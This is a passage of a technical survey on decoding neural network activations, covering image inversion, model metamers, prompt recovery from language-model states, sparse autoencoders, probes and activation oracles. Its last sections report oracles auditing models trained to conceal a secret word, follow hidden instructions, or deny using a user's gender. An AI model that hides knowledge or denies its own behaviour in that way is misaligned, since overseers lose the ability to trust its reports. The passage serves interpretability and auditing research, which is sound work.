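Mahendran and Vedaldi used one penalty to keep pixel values in a normal range and another to discourage differences between neighbouring pixels. For most of their results, the second penalty was the sum of the squared differences. A rise in brightness from 0 to 4 adds 16 to this penalty if it happens between two neighbouring pixels, but only 4 if it happens in four equal steps. This prior therefore favours smooth images and softens edges.

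The search starts from random noise. At each step, it calculates how changing each pixel would affect the objective and adjusts the whole image accordingly. This only requires the network's operations to have usable derivatives, so the same procedure works at any layer.

### What an image classifier retains

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for 100 photographs that weren't in its training set. Inverting the first few layers recovered nearly the original image. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers, whose units each respond to a limited region of the image, were photographically faithful but became fuzzier with depth.

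The next layers are fully connected, so every unit receives input from the whole picture. Reconstructions from these layers contained parts similar to those in the original, but in different arrangements. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos or flamingo parts at different positions and sizes. Some parts were still identifiable in reconstructions from the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers.

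The researchers measured the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two test photographs. They repeated the search with three strengths of the smoothness prior.

| Layer | Weak prior | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
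| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Last fully connected | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

For the deeper layers they preferred the strongest prior because it produced images people could interpret. Weakening it by a factor of 100 reduced the error at the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images then barely resembled natural ones. Most of the natural appearance of the deep reconstructions therefore came from the prior. The errors are also a poor guide to how much of the image a layer retains, because they compare activations, not images. They are lowest at the last layer, where the reconstructions look least like the original.

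### Trained inverses and blur

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn AlexNet's activations into images. This network is a direct decoder that learns its prior from the training photographs. It takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

Training minimised the squared difference between the output and the true image. The best possible output under this measure is the posterior mean,

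f(h) = E[x | h]

which is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activation, weighted by their probability. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the matching images and white (1) in the other half. Grey (0.5) always has a squared error of 0.25, while guessing black or white has an average error of 0.5. The output is therefore blurred wherever the matching images disagree, as in the brain decoder that averaged library images.

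Reconstructions from AlexNet's last layers were blurry but had roughly the right colours and object positions. Even the predicted class probabilities were enough to recover colours and rough outlines. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same depth were sharper but had lost colour and position. Their search returns one image that matches the activations, and its smoothness prior contains no information about which colours are likely. A wrong colour in the result therefore doesn't show that the layer discarded colour.

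A correct colour in the reconstruction doesn't prove that the layer retained it. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted hand-designed features computed from greyscale pictures. Their trained network often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, although the features contained no colour. It had learned which colours usually go with which textures, and it sometimes produced the wrong colour.

To estimate how much detail AlexNet had lost by being trained as a classifier, the researchers also trained versions in which AlexNet's own weights could change to improve reconstruction. Images reconstructed from the deep layers were much better in these versions, so the layers were large enough to hold more detail, which training for classification had left out.

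### Combining a prior with a classifier

Hand-designed priors are too weak to produce realistic images from deep layers, and averaging produces blur. An image generator can avoid both problems. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes an early method, DGN-AM, that searches a generator's inputs for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit in a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues added a prior over those inputs in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016). For an image *x* and a class *y*, the principle is

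p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor is the prior over images, and the classifier provides the second. Suppose the classifier gives the label "volcano" a probability of 0.99 for a patch of static and 0.90 for a photograph of a volcano. If the prior makes the photograph a million times as probable as the static, the product is about 900,000 times as large for the photograph.

The survey describes the method in logarithmic form, as a sum of interchangeable terms, so a user can replace the classifier without retraining the generator. The method conditions on a class instead of a full activation vector, so it shows what kind of natural image a classifier assigns to that class but doesn't recover a particular input.

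### Inversion with diffusion models

Diffusion models can produce several sharp candidate images for one activation. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) attached a trainable module to a pretrained diffusion model so that a classifier's activations could guide the images it generates. They used the last layer that still has a separate vector for each region of the image. In the classifier ResNet50, this layer's output is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. For comparison, they also trained versions that received only the average over the grid.

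They reconstructed 10,000 photographs for each of three classifiers. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It also gives the share of reconstructions that the classifier put in the same top category as the original photograph. The last column comes from a baseline in which the generator received a text prompt naming a category and no activations.

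| Classifier | Similarity, full grid | Same category, full grid | Same category, average only | Prompted category, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

The category scores are weak evidence of detailed recovery, since a prompt with the category's name scores about as well. The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 are better evidence, because they closely match the originals in layout, colour and fine detail, which a category name can't specify. However, the reconstructed images don't reproduce the target activations exactly, as the similarities of about 0.6 show. Some of the detail may also come from the decoder's prior, as with brain reconstructions. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes this point about trained inverses in general.

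Two more papers treat inversion as a generation problem. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) reconstructs images from the features of DINOv2, an image network trained without category labels. The better of its two models reached a structural similarity of 0.48 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 16.86 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 14% of the full brightness range. The paper describes this as a sign of very good local information, but an error of that size leaves plenty of detail wrong. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) works backwards through an image network in stages. Many earlier activations can lead to the same later one, so the method samples at each stage until it reaches a shallow level where image detail survives, then switches to a fixed decoder.

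### Model metamers

A strong prior hides how many unnatural inputs would produce the same activations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues removed the prior to find such inputs. They started from white noise and changed it until its activations at one stage of a network nearly matched those of a natural image or sound. They call the result a model metamer, after metamers in human vision, such as two physically different lights that look the same colour.

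The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of random pairs matched each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. Correlations between matched activations were typically close to 1. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. In tests of the first five networks, 22 participants recognized metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance (about 6%) for the latest stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise.

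The same decline occurred in networks trained on larger datasets, in networks trained without labels, and in two speech networks for which listeners chose from 793 words. Some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but no network passed the test. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks often couldn't either, which means that much of the mismatch is specific to each network.

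A late-stage metamer has practically the same likelihood as the original photograph, so a decoder that returns the photograph does so because of its prior. Certain noise patterns therefore also produce a late layer's "dog" response, but a decoder with a natural-image prior never shows them.

Conversely, many different activations can lead back to one input. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to activations before inverting them. In the lower layers of the image network VGG19, they could still recover an image that correlated above 0.9 with the original image when the noisy activation correlated only 0.3 with the original activation. Results were similar in the lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m, but worse in GPT-2. Onoo and colleagues attribute the successful recovery to redundancy, since these layers use many more numbers than are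 needed to identify the input.

A clean reconstruction doesn't prove that the activation came from the reconstructed input. This matters for steering, in which researchers add a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that almost surely no prompt can produce the resulting activations. An inversion method may still output a prompt for them.

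### Recovering text

Much of the work on text starts from an embedding, a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search systems often store embeddings in place of the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes two trained methods for recovering the text from an embedding. GEIA decodes the text directly from the vector. Vec2Text generates an initial text with a direct decoder, computes that text's embedding with the encoding model, and uses a trained corrector to revise the text until its embedding is close to the target.

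A language model's activations can identify its input text exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the map from prompts to final activations at the last token is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same activation.

Different prompts can produce different activations even though many operations inside a language model send different vectors to the same result. Prompts form a finite set of points, and a map can keep these points apart even if it merges most of the space. For example, a + √2·b gives the same value for infinitely many pairs of real numbers, but never for two different pairs of whole numbers.

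The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has probability zero of choosing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the same holds for all pairs at once. The proof then shows that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes doesn't move randomly initialised weights to values where two prompts have the same activations.

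The theorem covers models with a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Someone could deliberately build a model for which it fails, for instance by giving two tokens identical embedding vectors. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that this kind of proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training.

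The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Von Strauss tested Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few when they were rounded to 4 bits.

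### Searching for the prompt

If only one prompt fits the activation, its posterior probability is 1 under any prior that doesn't exclude it. That prompt still has to be found, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the activations at every token position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces that activation. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, and gradients help it try likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of this length, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues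 leave an efficient algorithm for future work.

The method tolerates noise if the error in an activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. With larger errors, several tokens could fit, and a prior over text would again help.

Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower search that treats each token as a continuous vector and converts it to a real token only at the end. Given GPT-2's last-layer activations for 10-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with its standard settings and 97.5% with more steps and candidates. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison and was 27 to 47 times faster. A user of the slower method can detect a failure without knowing the original text, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch that spreads to later positions. By the end of the prompt, the total error is about ten orders of magnitude larger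 than after a correct recovery. Both papers conclude that stored activations need the same privacy protection as the text.

### Recovering a prompt without finding its concepts

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives interpretability research a sound foundation, because when a probe fails, the information is still in the activation. But as with decoding faces and houses from the retina, being able to work something out from an activation doesn't show that the model has computed it. For example, an activation that determines the whole prompt also determines whether the prompt has a prime number of letters, even if the model never computed this.

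The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about dogs or formal tone, but in principle its activations still uniquely identify the prompt. Exact recovery of the prompt is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a concept.

Suppose a prompt reads "The doctor thanked the nurse because she had stayed late." Perfectly inverting a model's activations would recover this sentence, which the experimenter may already have, but would not show whether the model had linked "she" to the doctor or the nurse. Inversion would give the same sentence for two models that linked "she" to different people.

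## Splitting activations into features with a sparsity prior

Researchers often look for the concepts that inversion doesn't reveal by writing an activation as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies with the input. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, makes it hard to recover the features from their sum. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so if it stores a million features, their directions must overlap.

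### Interference between features

Suppose each feature has a random direction of length 1 in *d* dimensions. The activation is h = Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and zⱼ is its strength. The simplest way to read the first feature is to take the dot product of its direction with the activation:

w₁ · h = z₁ + Σⱼ zⱼ (w₁ · wⱼ), summing over the other features

The first term is the strength we want, and the rest is interference. The squares of a unit vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so the squared dot product of two random directions is 1/*d* on average. If *k* other features are active at strength 1, the interference has variance *k*/*d* and standard deviation of about √(*k*/*d*). For *k* = 100 and *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation is 10/64, or about 0.16.

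The total number of stored features doesn't appear in this formula. A layer can hold a million features with little interference as long as few are active at once. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) relate this to a theorem that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension.

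Interference of 0.16 causes few errors when reading a single feature that is either absent (0) or fully present (1). When reading all million features, however, about 0.07% of the absent ones exceed a threshold of 0.5 by chance, producing roughly 700 false detections alongside the 100 real ones. Raising the threshold to 0.74 cuts the false detections to about one, but misses about five of the 100 real features and would miss nearly every feature active at strength 0.3.

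A trained probe can reduce the interference by giving negative weight to the directions that often cause it, but it can't cancel a million of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and 20,000 with a linear one. Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors, but a layer with 4,096 dimensions falls well between them. A concept can therefore have its own direction in a layer even if no linear probe reads it reliably.

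### Sparse coding as Bayesian decoding

The nonlinear methods rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores "dog" along (1, 0), "snow" along (0, 1) and "husky" along (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are 0.6 for "dog", 0.8 for "snow" and 1 for "husky", so a threshold of 0.5 detects all three. But the activation could come from "husky" alone at strength 1, or from "dog" at 0.6 and "snow" at 0.8. Both combinations reproduce the activation exactly, so they have the same likelihood and the choice between them depends on the prior.

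Sparse coding uses a Laplace prior, p(z) ∝ exp(−Σⱼ|zⱼ|/b), which has the same form as the sparseness prior on wavelets. The absolute strengths add up to 1 for "husky" alone and 1.4 for "dog" with "snow", so with b = 0.2, "husky" is exp(0.4/0.2) ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "dog" with "snow" under the prior. The two explanations would be equally probable under a Gaussian prior, because the squared strengths add up to 1 in both. A mixture of all three features, at strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, would be more probable than either, because its squared strengths add up to only 0.5.

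The dictionary *D*, a matrix with one feature direction per column, is a linear encoding model that predicts the activation Dz from the strengths *z*. If the prediction error is Gaussian with variance σ² in each dimension, the most probable strengths are

ẑ = argmin ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|, with λ = σ²/b

As in ridge regression, the first term comes from the likelihood and the second, an L1 penalty, comes from the prior. Sparse coding is therefore MAP decoding with feature strengths as the content. For a single feature, the solution subtracts λ from the dot product and sets the result to zero if it is negative. With λ = 0.2, interference of 0.16 is removed and a true strength of 1 is estimated as 0.8, so the penalty removes small errors but also lowers the estimates of real strengths.

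When there are many features, an algorithm starts with every strength at zero. At each step, it adjusts the strengths to fit the part of the activation that is still unexplained and shrinks them slightly. Once "husky" accounts for the activation, there is nothing left for "dog" or "snow" to explain.

Researchers don't know the dictionary of a real network, so they alternate between finding the strengths and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the error. They also limit the length of each direction, because doubling the lengths and halving the strengths would otherwise lower the penalty without changing the prediction. Olshausen and Field introduced this approach in 1996 for natural images, and the patterns it learned resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

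The sparsity prior also helps to choose between dictionaries. A Laplace prior can distinguish the features "dog" and "wolf" from their sum and difference, which ridge regression could not. A picture of a dog is represented by one feature of strength 1 in the original dictionary, but by two of strength 0.71 with the sum and difference. The original pair therefore fits the prior better if dogs and wolves rarely appear together.

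### One learned pass instead of a search

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with an encoder that computes all the strengths in one pass:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = Dz + b₀

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training fits the encoder weights Wₑ, the dictionary *D* and the two offsets together, using the same kind of objective as sparse coding. This is called amortised inference because the computation used to learn how to infer the strengths is spread over all later activations. The amortisation gap is how much less accurate the encoder is than the best possible search. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal code for every activation.

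The standard encoder computes each strength from a single weighted sum. In the husky example, the weights (1, −0.75) prevent a false detection of "dog", since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But with those weights, "dog" at 0.5 and "snow" at 0.8 together give −0.1, so the encoder misses "dog". A search would also make mistakes in this example because two dimensions are too few. O'Neill and colleagues prove that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active, no encoder of this form recovers every sparse combination, even when a search could.

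O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between sparse coding and an SAE on artificial eight-dimensional data with 16 features, three of them active at a time. When all methods had to learn the dictionary, the correlation between estimated and true feature strengths was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. But on activations from GPT-2, sparse coding's features were no easier to label than the SAE's. The median F1 score for predicting which examples activated a feature from its label was about 0.6 for both methods (1 is perfect), compared with 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer. The researchers suspect they had not tuned sparse coding well enough.

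Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that a poor dictionary is a larger problem than the encoder. They tested on artificial data with feature combinations that never occurred in training. For example, feature 1 might appear only with feature 2 during training and only with feature 3 in the test. With the true dictionary, using a search to find the active features gave about 97% accuracy in classifying the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. But replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a search hardly helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

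Sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 92% accuracy on new combinations when there were at most 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. At 10,000 features it also failed to find the right directions, and its estimated feature strengths correlated at only about 0.3 with the true ones. More training data helped sparse coding in a smaller test but did not close the gap for SAEs.

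### Priors in TopK and JumpReLU variants

Newer SAEs change how the encoder sets strengths to zero. TopK keeps the *K* largest values for each activation. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU keeps each value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and training penalises the number of active features, known as L0, instead of their total strength. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives the prior that corresponds to each variant.

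| SAE | Assumed number of active features | Assumed strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Not fixed | Laplace, so small values are more likely |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | Variable, with a fixed penalty for each | All values in a range equally likely |
| TopK | Exactly *K* | All values in a range equally likely |
| BatchTopK | *K* on average | All values in a range equally likely |

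One feature of strength 4 has the same L1 penalty as two of strength 2. The L0 penalty is lower for the single feature and does not increase with its strength, so it avoids the systematic understatement of strengths that the L1 penalty causes. The Bayesian interpretation is still only approximate for all four variants, since the encoder may be unable to produce the most probable code.

None of these priors includes relations between concepts. For a given number of active features, the TopK prior makes "dog" as likely to appear with "parliament" as with "leash". An SAE can still detect "dog" and "leash" together when both are clearly present in the activation, but the prior doesn't help it do so.

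### Priors over successive tokens

SAE training normally adds up a separate error and penalty for every token. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the implied prior for a text of *T* tokens is a product:

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_T)

Here zₜ contains all the feature strengths at token *t*. Under this prior, a story that mentions a dog in one sentence is no more likely than any other text to involve a dog in the next. The prior also assumes that the number of active features has the same distribution at the beginning and end of a text.

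Language-model activations don't fit these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations for the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. They also estimated the number of dimensions along which activations varied at each position, and found that it rose steadily through the text.

An SAE with an independent prior can still detect "dog" at every token if the evidence is strong each time. A more serious problem arises when the SAE can use too few features. If activations near some point vary along 20 dimensions but the SAE can use only ten features at once, no single set of ten can reproduce them all accurately. Lubana and colleagues prove that an accurate SAE must then switch between sets of features, even for activations that are close together. A gradual change in meaning can therefore look like a series of unrelated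 features turning on and off.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. An attention layer computes the predictable part by taking a weighted average over earlier tokens. A standard sparse encoder handles the new part, which is the only part with an independent prior. On web-text activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE.

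The researchers split the activations into slow and fast changes over the text and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. On 50 artificial stories, its codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. The method itself partly produces these results, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the text is about.

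A test with misleading sentences is harder to explain this way. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take "the old man" as a phrase. Grouping the tokens by their predictable codes gave the correct structure, while standard SAE codes gave the misleading one. The researchers also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Between the two versions, similarities between the phrases hardly changed for the predictable codes but changed greatly for SAE codes.

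In another experiment, the model read a 500-step random walk through a network of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. Lubana and colleagues then edited the final activation to represent a different word. Edits based on the predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for only four of the nine words, but edits based on the other codes did so for none. This is some evidence that the model uses the structure captured by the predictable code.

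The advantage may depend on the layer. In a late layer of a Llama model, the predictable part did not come to dominate as it did in middle layers. Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAE priors may suit late layers better. They also acknowledge that the new information at successive tokens may not be independent.

Other methods make different assumptions about time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level features stay roughly constant throughout a text while low-level ones vary from token to token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes this method and Temporal Feature Analysis for dividing features into types in advance, and instead learns from the data how long each feature tends to persist.

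### What large dictionaries found

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not people can understand those features. Still, many features in large language models appear to match concepts. O'Neill and colleagues summarise several projects from 2024, including a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and a collection of SAEs covering all layers of the Gemma 2 models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found abstract features that responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. Some, such as features for deception, bias and dangerous content, appeared relevant to safety.

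The 2024 commentary *EIS XIII* criticised Anthropic's SAE research for relying on illustrative examples and selected demonstrations. A list of convincing features doesn't show how many others are meaningless, or whether the dictionary contains a concept that a user needs. The commentary called for evidence that SAEs are competitive with other methods for diagnosing and fixing problems in models.

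### Comparisons with linear probes

Linear probes provide such a comparison because they can detect a known concept without a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a classifier on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations.

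The researchers simulated a user who tries every method and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. With plenty of training examples, the SAE classifier was the best choice on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the options slightly lowered average performance on new data. It also gave no improvement on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some training labels were wrong, which are the conditions where a good prior should help most.

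SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language. Part of the problem was that the classifiers used irrelevant features. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", one of the eight features most associated with the phrase had a label about scientific experiments. For this task and one other, keeping only the feature with the most relevant label raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052.

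Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Partly for this reason, they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such tests reveal little about the quality of SAE features. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept and uses the whole activation, whereas an SAE finds its features without labels and loses some information. Marks argued that even perfect features might not improve classification. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a clear gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept, and that they had also based their decision on other failed applications and known flaws in SAEs.

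Later results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the SAE and the test. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found average accuracies of 94.6% for a TopK SAE, 95.6% for a linear probe and 95.8% for sparse coding. These datasets didn't test new combinations of concepts, where sparse coding should have its largest advantage.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested SAEs whose encoders use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. Accuracy when classifying with a single feature rose from 0.667 to about 0.81. Reconstruction quality was almost the same as for a standard SAE, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that individual concepts have clear features.

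The choice of baseline also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that SAE features combined across all tokens had looked better than ordinary probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, but much of that advantage disappeared when the probes could also combine information across tokens. The survey cautions that studies with positive and negative results often differ in several such choices, so they don't necessarily contradict one another.

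### Discovering concepts without labels

*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. A probe can't do this because someone must first choose a concept and label examples. In their follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues consider it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs, but distinguish this from believing that current ones work well.

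In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in estimates of a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, although no single SAE feature passed the tests for this concept. But the SAE found separate features for clean and auxiliary detector activity without being given labels. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, combined the two into one direction.

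SAEs may also help remove an unwanted concept when no suitable labels exist. Marks cites an experiment with a classifier that relied on gender in people's biographies. Researchers identified gender-related SAE features by inspection and removed their influence without labelled data that isolated gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and the evidence therefore weaker, but still expects the approach to be useful when no such shortcut is available.

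## Training a language model to describe activations

Some newer decoders produce written answers to questions about activations, unlike probes and sparse autoencoders. The model that Li and colleagues trained to write labels for features is a narrow example. More general decoders of this kind have a prior, as probes do, but it is much harder to identify and correct than a probe's.

### The prior in a linear probe

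As in the example with dogs and wolves, a linear probe learns the class frequencies in its training set. In logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, the log odds that the concept is present are a weighted sum of the activation *h* plus an offset *b*:

log odds = w · h + b

The offset includes the log prior odds from the training set, which are 0 if half of the examples contain the concept.

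A user who knows how common the concept is in practice can correct the output:

corrected odds = reported odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a probe trained on balanced classes outputs a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the concept occurs in only 1% of real cases, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 0.08, so eleven out of twelve such detections would be false. The probe would have to output 0.99 for the concept to be as likely present as absent.

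The correction adds log(1/99), or about −4.6, to *b*. It works only if the probe's probabilities were accurate on balanced data and the real examples resemble the training examples. Changing the offset won't help a lie detector trained on blatant lies find subtle ones.

### Decoding without training

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the language model's own output layer as a decoder. This layer normally converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token's probabilities. If "dog" scores 5 and "cat" scores 3, "dog" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. The logit lens applies the output layer to an activation from an earlier layer instead.

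The method takes little compute, but it can decode only single tokens. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that the method shows only the next token the model will write. A concept such as "formal tone" may affect many later words without corresponding to any one of them.

SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, can produce longer descriptions. The user writes a prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, then inserts the activation at the placeholder's position. The model's remaining layers process it like any other activation. Nobody trained the model to handle such input, so the results depend on whether the inserted activation resembles what those layers normally receive.

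### How an activation oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. They trained a language model on pairs of questions and answers about activations from conversations in which a system prompt told the assistant how to behave. A typical question was "What is the assistant's tone?", with the answer "Formal and professional".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, the model under study, with a small set of additional trained weights. It works in four steps:

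1. The target model processes a text, and the user records its activations at one layer for one or more tokens.
2. The user writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question.
3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes an answer.

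If *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and *v* is the recorded one, the injection formula is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This scales the recorded activation *v* to the length of *h*, the activation already there. For example, if *h* = (0, 10) and *v* = (30, 40), the lengths are 10 and 50, and the result is (0, 10) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 18). A recorded activation of (3, 4) would give the same result, because the formula keeps only its direction. The oracle therefore can't distinguish a strong activation from a weak one in the same direction. The researchers add the vectors because replacing *h* made the activations at the placeholders grow about 100,000-fold during training.

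The training set has about a million examples of three types.

| Type | Examples | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before (or after) these? | The actual tokens |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this a negative review?" | "Yes" |
| System prompt | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | "Formal and professional" |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply training examples. But it also trains the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, which makes it harder to tell whether a description goes beyond the input. For Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

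### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on activations from the original models only, then tested them on versions of those models that had received further training. In one task, 20 models each give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle receives activations from a conversation that doesn't contain the word and is asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals (one based on the logit lens).

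For models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that use the user's gender but deny knowing it, the oracle identified the gender 97% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The strongest method that didn't use internals had the target model continue a sentence such as "The secret is...". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks.

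In a fourth task, the oracle described the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice, for instance about finance. An auditing agent used these descriptions to guess what the training was about. It averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that requires tuning for each task. The highest achievable score was probably close to 2, because most of the models showed none of the broader misbehaviour needed for a higher score.

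The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. They shuffled the facts among the people so that the oracle couldn't guess a country or a favourite food from the name. Oracles for three open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for Patchscopes. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The scores may be low partly because the activations don't encode the facts robustly, since the target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the facts but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

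### A prior learned from answers and questions

For an activation *h*, a question *q* and an answer *a*, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | h, q) ∝ p(h | a, q) × p(a | q)

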